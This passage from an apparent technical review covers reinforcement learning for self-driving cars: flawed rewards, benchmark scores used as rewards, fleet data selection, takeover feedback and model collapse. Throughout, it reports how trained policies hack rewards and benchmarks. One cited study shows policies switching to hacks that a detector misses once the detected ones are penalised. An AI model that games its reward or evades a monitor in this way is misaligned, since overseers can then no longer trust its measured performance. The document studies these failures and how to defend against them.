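points, so training makes it more frequent. The average turns negative only if the crash penalty exceeds 200 points. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: training raises the reward while the driving gets worse by the standard the developers care about. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that the term unfairly blames the policy, which has correctly optimised a flawed function.

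A very large penalty causes the opposite problem. With a penalty of 1,000 points, a beginner policy with the same 5 per cent risk loses 40 points on average for every such 10 metres, while a parked car loses nothing. The policy therefore learns to stand still and never gets the practice that would bring its risk below 1 per cent, where driving scores better than standing still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the policy improves.

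In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large reward for speed produced a policy that only accelerated, so its drives soon ended in collisions. After the researchers lowered that reward, a later version changed lanes endlessly, so they added a reward for keeping to the rightmost lane. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model earned a high reward for speed by bringing most of its vehicles to a standstill.

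### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the reward used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of what the developers really want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

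In the example, $\pi$ waits behind the van and $\pi'$ squeezes past. The definition and the main result have the same form as those for exploitable simulators. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

When there is a finite set of policies to choose from, a simplified reward can be safe, but small changes in the true values can make it unsafe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets 1 point in training for each of three rooms it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the simplification does no harm. If the third room is worth 3, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two, but the training reward is higher for cleaning those two.

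Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since training may never find the bad pair of policies, as with simulators. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and starts instead from a reward that correlates with the true one under some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally states the resulting test, under which a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. For driving, a natural reference is the policy trained on human recordings, so the test is whether reinforcement learning made that policy worse.

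### Checking a reward on paper

A developer can find some faults in a reward without training a model. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for this and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which they examined in detail.

One way to check a reward is to compare its scores for two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Everyone would rank the parked car higher, but the reward in the example scores the crash far higher. On a 10 km trip, the car that crashes earns 4,900 points (5,000 for distance minus 100 for the crash), and the parked car earns zero.

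A further check asks how rare crashes must be before driving scores better than staying parked. With 1 point per metre and a penalty of $P$ points, a policy that crashes once every $D$ metres earns an average of

$$1-\frac{P}{D}$$

points per metre, which is positive when $D$ is greater than $P$. A penalty of 100 therefore makes a crash every 101 metres better than not driving. To demand 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty would have to be 500 million points.

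These calculations were possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash above the parked car. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

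Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as results, a practice called *reward shaping*. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. This may be why Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed and patched them. But a patch that works for one algorithm and length of training may fail with a different algorithm or length of training.

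These checks examine the reward, not the trained policy. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked can still produce good driving if the policy learns to arrive safely, because that earns more reward than either.

### CaRL's case for a simple reward

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue that complicated rewards also limit how much a policy can learn. They compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier policy trained in the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching the speed, position and orientation set by hand-written rules.

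At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies trained on this reward learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one. Most eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policies approached green lights unusually slowly.

CaRL's reward at each time step is

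$$r_t=\mathrm{RC}_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T.$$

$\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completed in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is normally 1 but falls below 1 during a minor violation such as speeding. A collision or another major violation ends the drive, and $T$ subtracts an extra point for collisions and running red lights. A whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn unlimited reward by waiting at lights.

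CaRL's reward also reduces the incentive to squeeze past the slow van. Squeezing past gains 10 points under the first reward but almost nothing under CaRL's, because a car that waits will cover the same 10 metres later. The small remaining gain arises because the learning algorithm gives slightly more weight to earlier rewards. A crash halfway along the route forfeits the remaining 50 points. However, CaRL's reward still scores that crash above staying parked, since the crash earns 50 − 1 = 49 points. The developers keep $T$ small so that a beginner policy doesn't learn to stay parked.

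Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with different batch sizes (the number of driving steps used for each update). The table gives driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The simple reward did worse with small batches, which helps explain why earlier researchers preferred complicated ones. With the larger batch, policies trained on Roach's reward often learned not to drive at all, which still scored well for position and orientation.

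Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, so the researchers could increase training from 10 million to 300 million steps. The driving score rose to 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings and 73 for the rule-based planner PDM-Lite. The lead over Roach reflects both the reward and the extra training, because Roach's reward was not trained for that many steps. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, the best results among the learned planners compared. But the developers had to add a bonus for every moment without a major violation, because nuPlan's scenes continue after the car finishes its route. All of these planners received the exact positions of other vehicles, and none drove a real car.

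### When the benchmark becomes the reward

Many developers use a benchmark's score as the reward, according to Yang and colleagues' survey of post-training. The first version of NAVSIM scores a plan by

$$\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12},$$

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. As *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) sets out, driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping have no weight in this formula. NAVSIM's second version includes all three.

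*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical in every scored respect, except that one plan in each pair used a lane in the wrong direction. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and their scores differed from those of the other plans by an average of 0.00002.

They then compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. Lane keeping and direction are scored from 0 to 1. Heading jitter, in radians, is the total of how abruptly the planned path's turning changes, so lower is better.

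| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | Lane keeping | Direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

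The first three planners improved their score but got worse at lane keeping, while NoRD improved on every measure in the table. NoRD had the most room to improve, and it can choose only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

Some of the gains were real, as ReCogDrive-2B's score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.827 to 0.907 on a harder set of NAVSIM scenes. Whether its training counts as reward hacking depends on how much lane keeping a developer would sacrifice to have the car leave the road less often, and there is no agreed formula for weighing the two.

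Comfort counts toward the score but almost never affects the result. A plan passes if its motion stays within set limits, and only 0.14 per cent of the plans failed. Also, NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car following the plan, and the car's controller smooths out much of the jitter. When Zhu and colleagues removed 70 to 74 per cent of the jitter from the newer version of DiffusionDrive, its average score changed by less than 0.01.

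Closed-loop tests revealed the dependence on that controller. In 288 scenes, the researchers moved the car either with the simulated controller or by placing it exactly at its planned positions. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.697 to 0.834 with the controller but lowered it from 0.787 to 0.398 with exact placement, where road departures rose from 26 to 111. ReCogDrive showed the same reversal, but NoRD improved in both conditions.

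In an earlier set of drives with exact placement, 83 per cent of the retrained Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down. But each new plan set a speed for the same moment that was on average 2.2 m/s higher than in the previous plan, so the slowdown kept getting postponed. Exact placement is the less realistic of the two conditions, because a real car has a controller and can't jump to its planned position. The result shows that the benefit of the training depends on how the car carries out its plans, and a real car's controller will also differ from the simulated one.

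Some evidence supports NAVSIM's score as a measure of driving, although the score was a poor guide to the right-angle turns described earlier. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the driving score on Bench2Drive. Eight planners are a small sample, and a score that ranks different planners well can still become misleading once a planner is trained to raise it.

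SafeDrive, one of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which NAVSIM hardly penalises. Their own data make this doubtful, because the two planners that overtook SafeDrive in the Bench2Drive ranking made less progress on NAVSIM than SafeDrive did. The Bench2Drive protocol that Wang and colleagues used also reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

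### When one critic does every job

Fixed formulas can't measure whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right moment, so some developers train a critic to judge this. Yang and colleagues describe DriveCritic, a vision-language model trained on human choices between pairs of drives. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a critic that predicts the NAVSIM score and also judges whether a plan is legal and follows the navigation command. A critic that predicts a benchmark score has the same omissions as that score, plus its own prediction errors. Training on DriveReward's predicted NAVSIM score raised a policy's closed-loop driving score from 40.2 to 51.4, but training on the score calculated by rules raised it more.

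These errors matter more if the same critic sets the reward, selects the training data and judges the result. Suppose a policy makes 100 faults per million kilometres and the critic detects 80 of them. If training removes nine tenths of the detected faults, 8 of them remain, along with all 20 undetected ones. The critic's count falls by 90 per cent, from 80 to 8, but the true number falls by 72 per cent, from 100 to 28. The 20 undetected faults do not reduce the policy's reward, are not included as failures in the next training set, and are missed in the final evaluation. If one of them also saves time, as cutting close to a kerb might, training makes it more common.

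If three critics each missed 20 per cent of faults independently, only 0.8 per cent of faults would get past all three. Critics built from the same model or labels are unlikely to be independent, which is the concern about Waymo's shared base model.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from outside driving. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies could hack the reward in some ways that a detector recognised and in others that it missed. When the researchers penalised the detected hacks, the policies came to use the undetected ones at a high rate. A driving policy trained against a single critic could likewise shift to faults that the critic misses, but the driving studies described above did not test this.

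### How well the remedies work

One remedy is a second critic that looks for faults in the first. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to exploit a fixed reward model and an auditor to recognise the exploits. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits in others. But the auditor works from the reward model's internal signals, so it may miss anything those signals don't represent. In driving, Zhu and colleagues' simple measurements of jitter and direction exposed faults that the score had missed, with no need for a trained critic.

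A policy can also exploit a reward based directly on human judgement. Waymo's rater feedback score compares a plan with up to three paths that people have rated for the same scene. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the car maker Li Auto, identify two loopholes in this score. It checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path in between can wander. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, they instead checked the plan every second and combined all the rated paths with fixed weights.

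Their results also show how far a policy can adapt to the specific scenes that people have rated. They trained on 338 rated sequences and held out 100. The score of Curious-VLA, one of the models they compared, rose from 5.83 to 7.16 on all 438 sequences but only from 5.81 to 5.95 on the held-out ones. Their own model's score rose from 7.37 to 8.63 overall and from 7.70 to 8.21 on the held-out sequences, but they also used those sequences to choose the best version. Human takeovers are another source of preferences, but a person may not take over when the car drifts 30 cm towards the kerb.

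Hard constraints reduce the violations they cover. In NAVSIM's formula, leaving the road cancels the rest of the score, and ReCogDrive-2B, Qwen-Drive and NoRD all left the road less often on the harder scenes after reinforcement learning. TOAD, which searches for higher-scoring plans without retraining the policy, found plans that scored better on NAVSIM's first version but complied less with the driving direction. When it targeted the second version, which adds a penalty for wrong-way driving, compliance rose slightly.

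To guard against faults that nobody has listed, developers can penalise departures from human driving. *RAD* (2025) penalises both collisions and straying too far from the expert's path, and *DriveDPO* (2025) prefers plans that are both safe and similar to the human's. Zhu and colleagues' comparison gives some indirect evidence that this helps. ReCogDrive-2B trained on the NAVSIM score, and its jitter more than tripled. Qwen-Drive's reward also favoured closeness to the human path, and its jitter rose by only 15 per cent, although its gains still reversed under exact placement. NoRD, which was limited to human-derived paths, avoided both problems. The three planners differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of staying close to human driving.

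By Knox and colleagues' standard, rewarding closeness to a human path is reward shaping, since it specifies how to drive and not what to achieve. Like guided rollouts, it also relies on the human's path still being right when the policy's timing differs. CaRL's reward has no such term, and its developers warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

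## What does a fleet's choice of driving data leave out?

A reward or a critic can only score driving data that reaches the developer. Cars record far more than they can upload, so software in the car selects what to send, and other programs and people select what to keep. If none of them selects a recording of a car passing 20 cm from the kerb, the next version of the policy learns nothing from it.

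### From a car's log to a training example

*Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 survey of industry practice, divides the usual pipeline into seven stages: acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment. Companies rarely publish their selection rules, but a Tesla patent, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes one design in detail. Tesla applied for the patent in 2019, and it doesn't show what the company's cars run today.

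Suppose the driving network has trouble with tunnel exits. In the patent's design, the developers then take these steps:

1. They gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand example images and train a small *trigger classifier* to recognise tunnel exits.
2. They send the classifier to the cars over the air, without changing the driving software. The classifier doesn't analyse the camera image itself. It uses the output of an inner layer of the driving network, which the car computes anyway.
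3. The classifier scores what the car sees. If the score passes a threshold and other conditions hold, such as no more than one upload every 30 minutes, the car sends the recording with its location, speed, steering and whether automated driving was on.
4. People review the uploads, discard the mistakes and label the rest.
5. The developers train a new driving network on the enlarged data set and send it to the cars.

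A car might store 50 to 100 such classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla used the method to find stop signs partly hidden by other objects. Engineers trained a detector on the examples they had, sent it to the fleet, and got back tens of thousands more.

Developers select further once the recordings reach their servers. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a pipeline that filters recordings by map data, by conditions such as weather, and by how well an image matches a written description. Other models then propose labels, and another program checks them for errors. Finally, developers choose how often each example appears in training, usually including rare and difficult cases more often than they occur in real driving.

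Outsiders can examine a pipeline of this kind in the *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which its developers call the first open-source system to cover every stage. For commercial fleets, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### What the triggers pass over

In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) classify the triggers in use. The last column applies their categories to the car near the kerb.

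| Kind of trigger | What starts an upload | The pass at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A signal crosses a limit, as in hard braking | No upload, because the car drives smoothly |
| Semantic | A model recognises an object or scene that someone asked for | An upload only if someone asked for narrow streets |
| Error-based | Behaviour differs from what a model or rule predicts | An upload only if the limit is below 30 cm |
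| Dataset-specific | The recording is unlike those already in the data set | Uploads at first, then fewer as similar passes accumulate |

A dataset-specific trigger is the most likely of the four to catch a fault that nobody has thought of, but only while the fault is unusual. If the policy drifts on every narrow street, the drift soon looks normal. Reis and colleagues recommend such triggers because they can make a data set more balanced and diverse, but leave it to later work to test how different measures of balance and diversity affect the result.

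The design in Tesla's patent carries a further risk because its trigger classifier uses the driving network's own inner layer, and so can only recognise what that layer represents. If the network hardly distinguishes a low kerb from a painted line, the classifier will often miss low kerbs, even though the network needs those recordings most. Karpathy includes a partial remedy. Once enough cars have sent recordings from one place, the server can request uploads from every car nearby, whatever its classifier's score. This helps if the classifier misses an object from some angles, but not if it misses the object from every angle.

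Engineers also have to notice a problem before they can write a trigger for it. In the stop-sign case, they noticed because the software's boxes around hidden signs flickered. They would have seen no flicker around a sign that the software never detected.

Newer tools make triggers easier to write. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) uses a language model to turn a plain-language request into a trigger that runs in the car, but someone still has to know what to request. AIDE, a system described in *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), uses vision-language models to look for gaps in the data set. It works on stored data, so it can't recover a recording that the car has deleted.

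The same omissions can affect the tests. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Tesla's collection process also drives updates to the unit tests, and the patent allows uploads to be used for validation as well as training. A fault that no trigger recognises may therefore be missing from both the data that could correct it and the test that could reveal it.

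### Driving that stops happening

Better triggers can't recover a situation that the policy avoids. Let $N$ be the number of moments that the fleet drives through in a training round, and $p_k(x)$ the share of them in which situation $x$ occurs while policy $\pi_k$ is driving. Let $s(x)$ be the chance that the car uploads such a moment, and $r(x)$ the chance that the developer then keeps it. The expected number of new training examples is

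$$n_k(x)=N\,p_k(x)\,s(x)\,r(x).$$

Triggers change only $s$. If $p_k(x)$ is zero, so is the product.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 opportunities a week to turn left across oncoming traffic. One version of the policy takes them all and fails in 1 per cent, or 100 turns. The next version takes only 2,000, avoids the rest by detours, and still fails in 1 per cent, or 20 turns. Weekly failures have dropped by 80 per cent although the policy turns no better, and the developers have a fifth as many turns to learn from. They would see the problem if they counted failures per attempted turn, but not if they counted failures per kilometre.

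In cars with human drivers, people still make these turns when the system is off, and the patent's design also collects data then. A driverless fleet lacks that source unless the developer sends out separate cars with human drivers.

Software engineers described this kind of feedback before it became an issue for driving. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to distinguish two kinds of loop. In a *direct* feedback loop, a model influences its own future training data. In a *hidden* feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, changing either one alters what users click and therefore what the other learns. The fleet loop is direct by these definitions. It also contains something close to a hidden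 loop, because the policy's driving changes how closely people supervise it, and their supervision supplies part of its training data.

Sculley and colleagues consider *bandit algorithms* the theoretically correct answer to a direct loop, but warn that they may not scale to the number of actions in real problems. A bandit algorithm deliberately tries options for which it has little data, in order to learn from the results. On a road, trying unfamiliar manoeuvres for this purpose could also injure someone.

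### What a takeover records

When a supervising driver takes over, the developer gets both a sign that something went wrong and an example of what to do instead. But the number of takeovers depends on the drivers as well as the policy. If a policy fails on 10 of every 1,000 trips, at most once per trip, and drivers take over only when it fails, there will be at most 10 takeovers per 1,000 trips, and fewer if drivers miss some of the failures.

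| | Failures per 1,000 trips | Share that drivers catch | Takeovers | Failures among trips without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive drivers | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 of 992 |
| Drivers who have come to trust the car | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 of 996 |
| Better policy, attentive drivers | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 of 996 |

Takeovers have halved in the second row even though the policy is no safer, and in the third row because the policy has improved. A developer who counts only takeovers can't tell these two cases apart.

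Training suffers too if the developer treats every trip without a takeover as good driving. One earlier method, by Spencer and others, penalises the states just before a takeover and rewards those where none occurs. Under that rule, the share of failed trips among those counted as good triples as attention declines, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. These failures also won't be a random selection, because a half-attentive driver will probably still react to a sudden swerve but may miss a slow drift towards the kerb.

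Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied what happens when the driver reacts late. In their model, the driver adds up the policy's recent errors and takes over at time $t$ once the total exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha .$$

Here $c^*$ is the driver's sense of how bad each action is, and $w$ is how many steps back the driver considers. An inattentive driver has a high $\alpha$. If the car drifts 1 cm further off its line every tenth of a second, and the cost is the distance in centimetres, a driver with $\alpha=50$ takes over after one second, when the car is 10 cm off. A driver with $\alpha=200$ takes over after two seconds, when it is 20 cm off. If the car instead stays 5 cm off and $w$ is 30, the total cost never exceeds 155, so the driver with $\alpha=200$ never takes over.

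A late takeover shows the policy how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek tested this mainly in simple simulated traffic on a motorway, at a roundabout and at a junction, and found that late takeovers were less useful for training than prompt ones. They address this by learning a cost function from comparisons. If a driver with a high threshold for taking over did so after one stretch of driving, and a driver with the same or a lower threshold left another stretch alone, the first stretch must have been worse. Training then steers the policy away from actions with a high learned cost, even where no human corrected it. In simulation this method beat those that ignore delay, but it requires some information about how late each takeover was.

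The experiment doesn't establish that trust causes delay. The researchers raised the threshold as the policy improved because they assumed that drivers would become less attentive. They do report that people supervising the simulated cars delayed without being prompted. Some failed to react in time, others waited to see whether the policy would recover, and a few took over too late to prevent a crash. Measuring how quickly attention declines in real cars requires observing the same drivers over weeks or months of use.

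Attentive supervisors also produce biased labels. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), 8 people supervised a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks. The researchers used a separately trained reference policy to estimate how good each action was and how close the robot was to success. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress had stalled, so people were responding to the last few moments as a whole and not to a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than the reference policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations.

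If supervising drivers behave in the same way, they will take over more readily from a car that hesitates at a junction than from one that keeps moving but drives too close to the kerb. A policy trained on their takeovers would then learn to hesitate less, but not to keep its distance from the kerb. This is a conjecture, because the study involved no driving.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also identify a risk in using takeovers as a reward. Their method gives the policy a bonus for the actions the human took, which encourages it to try them. But reinforcement learning normally passes some credit back to earlier actions, which here are the mistakes that led to the takeover. The policy could therefore learn to make those mistakes in order to earn the bonus. To prevent this, they use two estimates of future reward. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other excludes it and supplies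 the value of later states, so the bonus can't reach earlier actions.

*TimelyDAgger* (2026) relies less on the supervisor to judge when to intervene. A program monitors a robot policy's internal features, requests a takeover when they look unfamiliar, and adjusts its threshold after each correction. This could help when the supervisor is tired, but the program would not request a takeover when the policy makes a mistake in familiar surroundings.

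### When the training system chooses what to collect

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its developer needs another way to find faults. In April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai announced a training system that helps decide which data to collect next. According to the press release *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0* (2026), the driving model produces a representation of its intention along with each decision. The system compares intentions with outcomes, identifies the types of scenario in which the model does badly, and assigns human teams to record those scenarios on real roads. Pony.ai then uses the recordings to correct the world model in which it trains the driving model. The company says it already uses the system across its driverless fleet, but the release includes no measurements of how well it works.

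Pony.ai's founder, Tiancheng Lou, makes the case for this arrangement in an interview with James (2026), *Tiancheng Lou, founder and CTO, Pony.ai on PonyWorld 2.0*. He says engineers no longer have to search enormous data sets and guess what to work on, because the system can separate errors of execution from bad decisions and from faults in the world model. This matters more as the fleet grows, and Pony.ai aims to have over 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. Lou also argues that logs from driverless cars show how people react to an AI driver, which data from human driving can't. That much is right, because a world model built only on human driving has no examples of those reactions to learn from.

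But Lou also says that the world model judges whether the policy drives well, so one system both judges the driving and selects the data, like the all-purpose critic described earlier. Suppose the policy plans to pass the kerb at 20 cm and does so. The outcome matches the plan, so if the world model also rates 20 cm as good driving, nothing prompts the system to issue a task.

The arrangement is less circular for prediction errors. If the world model predicts that a cyclist will keep riding and she stops, the recording shows the error, whatever standard of good driving the system uses. Self-diagnosis should therefore find gaps in the world model more reliably than gaps in that standard, though only in situations the fleet encounters. The human teams could provide a more independent check if they also recorded scenes that the system hadn't requested.

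### Looking beyond the triggers

Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a direct feedback loop or shielding part of the data from the model's influence, though they didn't measure the effect of either. In a fleet, the simplest way to add randomness is to choose some trips to upload by lottery. Suppose the developer of the policy that fails on 1 per cent of trips has people check a random 10,000 out of a million. They would find about 100 failures. About 80 of these would include a takeover if drivers were attentive, and about 40 if they weren't. Chance would usually shift these numbers by only 4 or 5, so the developer could detect a loss of attention from the sample that the takeover count alone wouldn't show.

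Random sampling is much less likely to catch rare faults. A random sample of 10,000 trips has only about a one in ten chance of including a failure that happens once in 100,000 trips. Developers therefore need triggers to find rare events, and random samples to measure how much the triggers miss. The people who check the sample must also recognise faults, and a pass with 20 cm of clearance may look fine to them.

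Developers can also correct their counts if they know each recording's chance of selection. A recording that had a chance $q$ of entering the sample stands for $1/q$ recordings, so each trip in a 1 per cent sample counts as 100. Finding 25 trips with a drift towards the kerb suggests about 2,500 in the fleet, give or take 500. Finding only one suggests 100, give or take 100, which is too uncertain to be much use. The method fails when $q$ is zero, so it can't account for events that only a trigger could have uploaded if no trigger fired. It also can't restore the left turns that the policy avoided.

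Keeping part of the data independent of the current policy would help with those turns. A developer could have people drive some cars on a fixed set of routes and store their logs separately. The developer would have to pay the drivers, but would continue to get examples of cars passing at the normal distance from the kerb.

*Shadow running* is a cheaper way to use human driving. The policy plans without controlling the car, and the car uploads a recording when the plan differs from the human's driving. The survey *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends it around emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters, to give near misses priority. This again favours dramatic events. Shadow running also shares the main weakness of open-loop tests, since developers never see what the policy would have done if the car had been 20 cm off the human's path.

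Coverage targets require developers to state in advance what the data must contain. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* derives such targets from ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The properties it requires of a data set include completeness, representativeness and independence. A data set is incomplete if, for example, it has no night driving although the car will drive at night. To find such gaps, engineers can apply prompts such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned contents and ask, for example, what would follow if the data had *no* pedestrians at night.

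Meeting a target guarantees only the properties that the target specifies. One example in the paper requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled rightly fails, but 10,000 labelled images of wide roads would pass. For the drifting car, the requirement would have to specify narrow streets, cyclists, and the distance to the kerb.

Independence means information must not leak between training and test data. Triggers make this harder because they can bring in many recordings of the same object at the same place, and some may end up in the training data and others in the test data. The paper cites researchers who split two public data sets by location and found that the measured performance of map-building models dropped significantly.

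Developers can also monitor the data for changes by comparing the distribution of new recordings with a reference. Sculley and colleagues warn that gradual feedback is hard to detect, and a fixed reference is one defence against it. Suppose that the average distance from the kerb falls by 6 cm with each of five releases, from 50 cm to 20 cm, and that a change of 10 cm sets off an alarm. The alarm never sounds if developers compare each release with the one before, but it sounds at the second release if they compare each with the original human driving.

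Crash reports and complaints come from people outside the loop, so they can reveal a fault the developer has no trigger for, as they did when robotaxis passed stopped school buses. They can also be used to test the triggers. If the developer's own selection had picked out 20 of 50 failures that outsiders reported, it caught 40 per cent of that group. The figure may be too low for failures in general, because a driver who takes over in time often prevents a crash that someone would have reported. Complaints are also more likely where many people are watching, so a car that drifts towards the kerb on an empty street may never cause one.

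## What happens when models learn from driving that models produced?

In the fleet loop, each new version of a policy learns partly from the driving of its predecessors. That is one of four routes by which model output can get into the training data:

| Route | What a model supplied | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of cars that an earlier version drove | The path the car took | The street and other people's reactions |
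| Labels from a teacher model | The judgement or path to learn | The recorded scene |
| Generated scenes | The images and often the events | The correct action, if an independent expert supplies it |
| Simulated traffic learned from roads with automated cars | The behaviour of some of the "other" cars | The behaviour of the human drivers |

The routes carry different risks. On the first, the policy still drives on real roads, so it can encounter a sofa in the lane even if no earlier version did. A scene generator whose training data contains no sofa in the lane probably won't produce one, and if it doesn't, a second generator trained only on its scenes can't learn that this happens.

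### How repeated copying loses variety

*Model collapse* is the decline of generative models over successive generations that train on model output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) attributes it to three kinds of error that add up from one generation to the next: too few samples, a model that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Two small calculations show that too few samples are enough to cause collapse on their own.

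For the first, suppose a policy's distance from the kerb varies from pass to pass according to a normal distribution. Record 100 passes, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 passes from that one, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average it therefore loses 1 per cent of the variance each time. After 100 training rounds the expected variance is

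$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\sigma_0^2\ \approx\ 0.37\,\sigma_0^2 .$$

Most runs end up lower than this average. In half of them, less than about 13 per cent of the variance remains.

The usual correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. After 100 rounds, half of the runs have less than about 36 per cent of the original variance, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling. Ott (2025) proves in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, that with this correction the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if each round's samples replace the previous round's and the number of samples grows no faster than linearly.

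A narrower range of distances from the kerb might even improve the driving. It does harm when the policy needs the variety, for example to leave more room on a street with many cyclists.

The second calculation concerns rare events. If an event has a chance of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 independent samples misses it with probability

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\ \approx\ 0.37 .$$

Rare events can disappear from the training data when models learn from driving that earlier models generated. Suppose an event occurs on average once in 10,000 samples. If a training set happens to contain no examples of it, a generator that reproduces the frequencies in that set will never produce it, and the event can't come back if the developer discards the older data. With 10,000 new samples in each round and the older data discarded, the chance that the event has disappeared by the tenth round is about 84 per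 cent. Keeping every sample protects an event that the first set contained, but if the first set missed it, only new recordings from the road can supply it.

Average scores can hide this kind of loss. Xie and Hu list early signs, including more probability on common outputs, less variety, and worse results on rare cases. They also warn that generating only the most likely outputs speeds up the process. A developer would be generating data this way if they built training drives by always executing the policy's most likely plan.

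### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

In simple models, keeping the data from earlier rounds limits the loss of variance. In the kerb example, if every round adds 100 passes and the developer keeps all earlier ones, the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of its original value, even with the uncorrected fit. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its sampling error has less effect on the fit.

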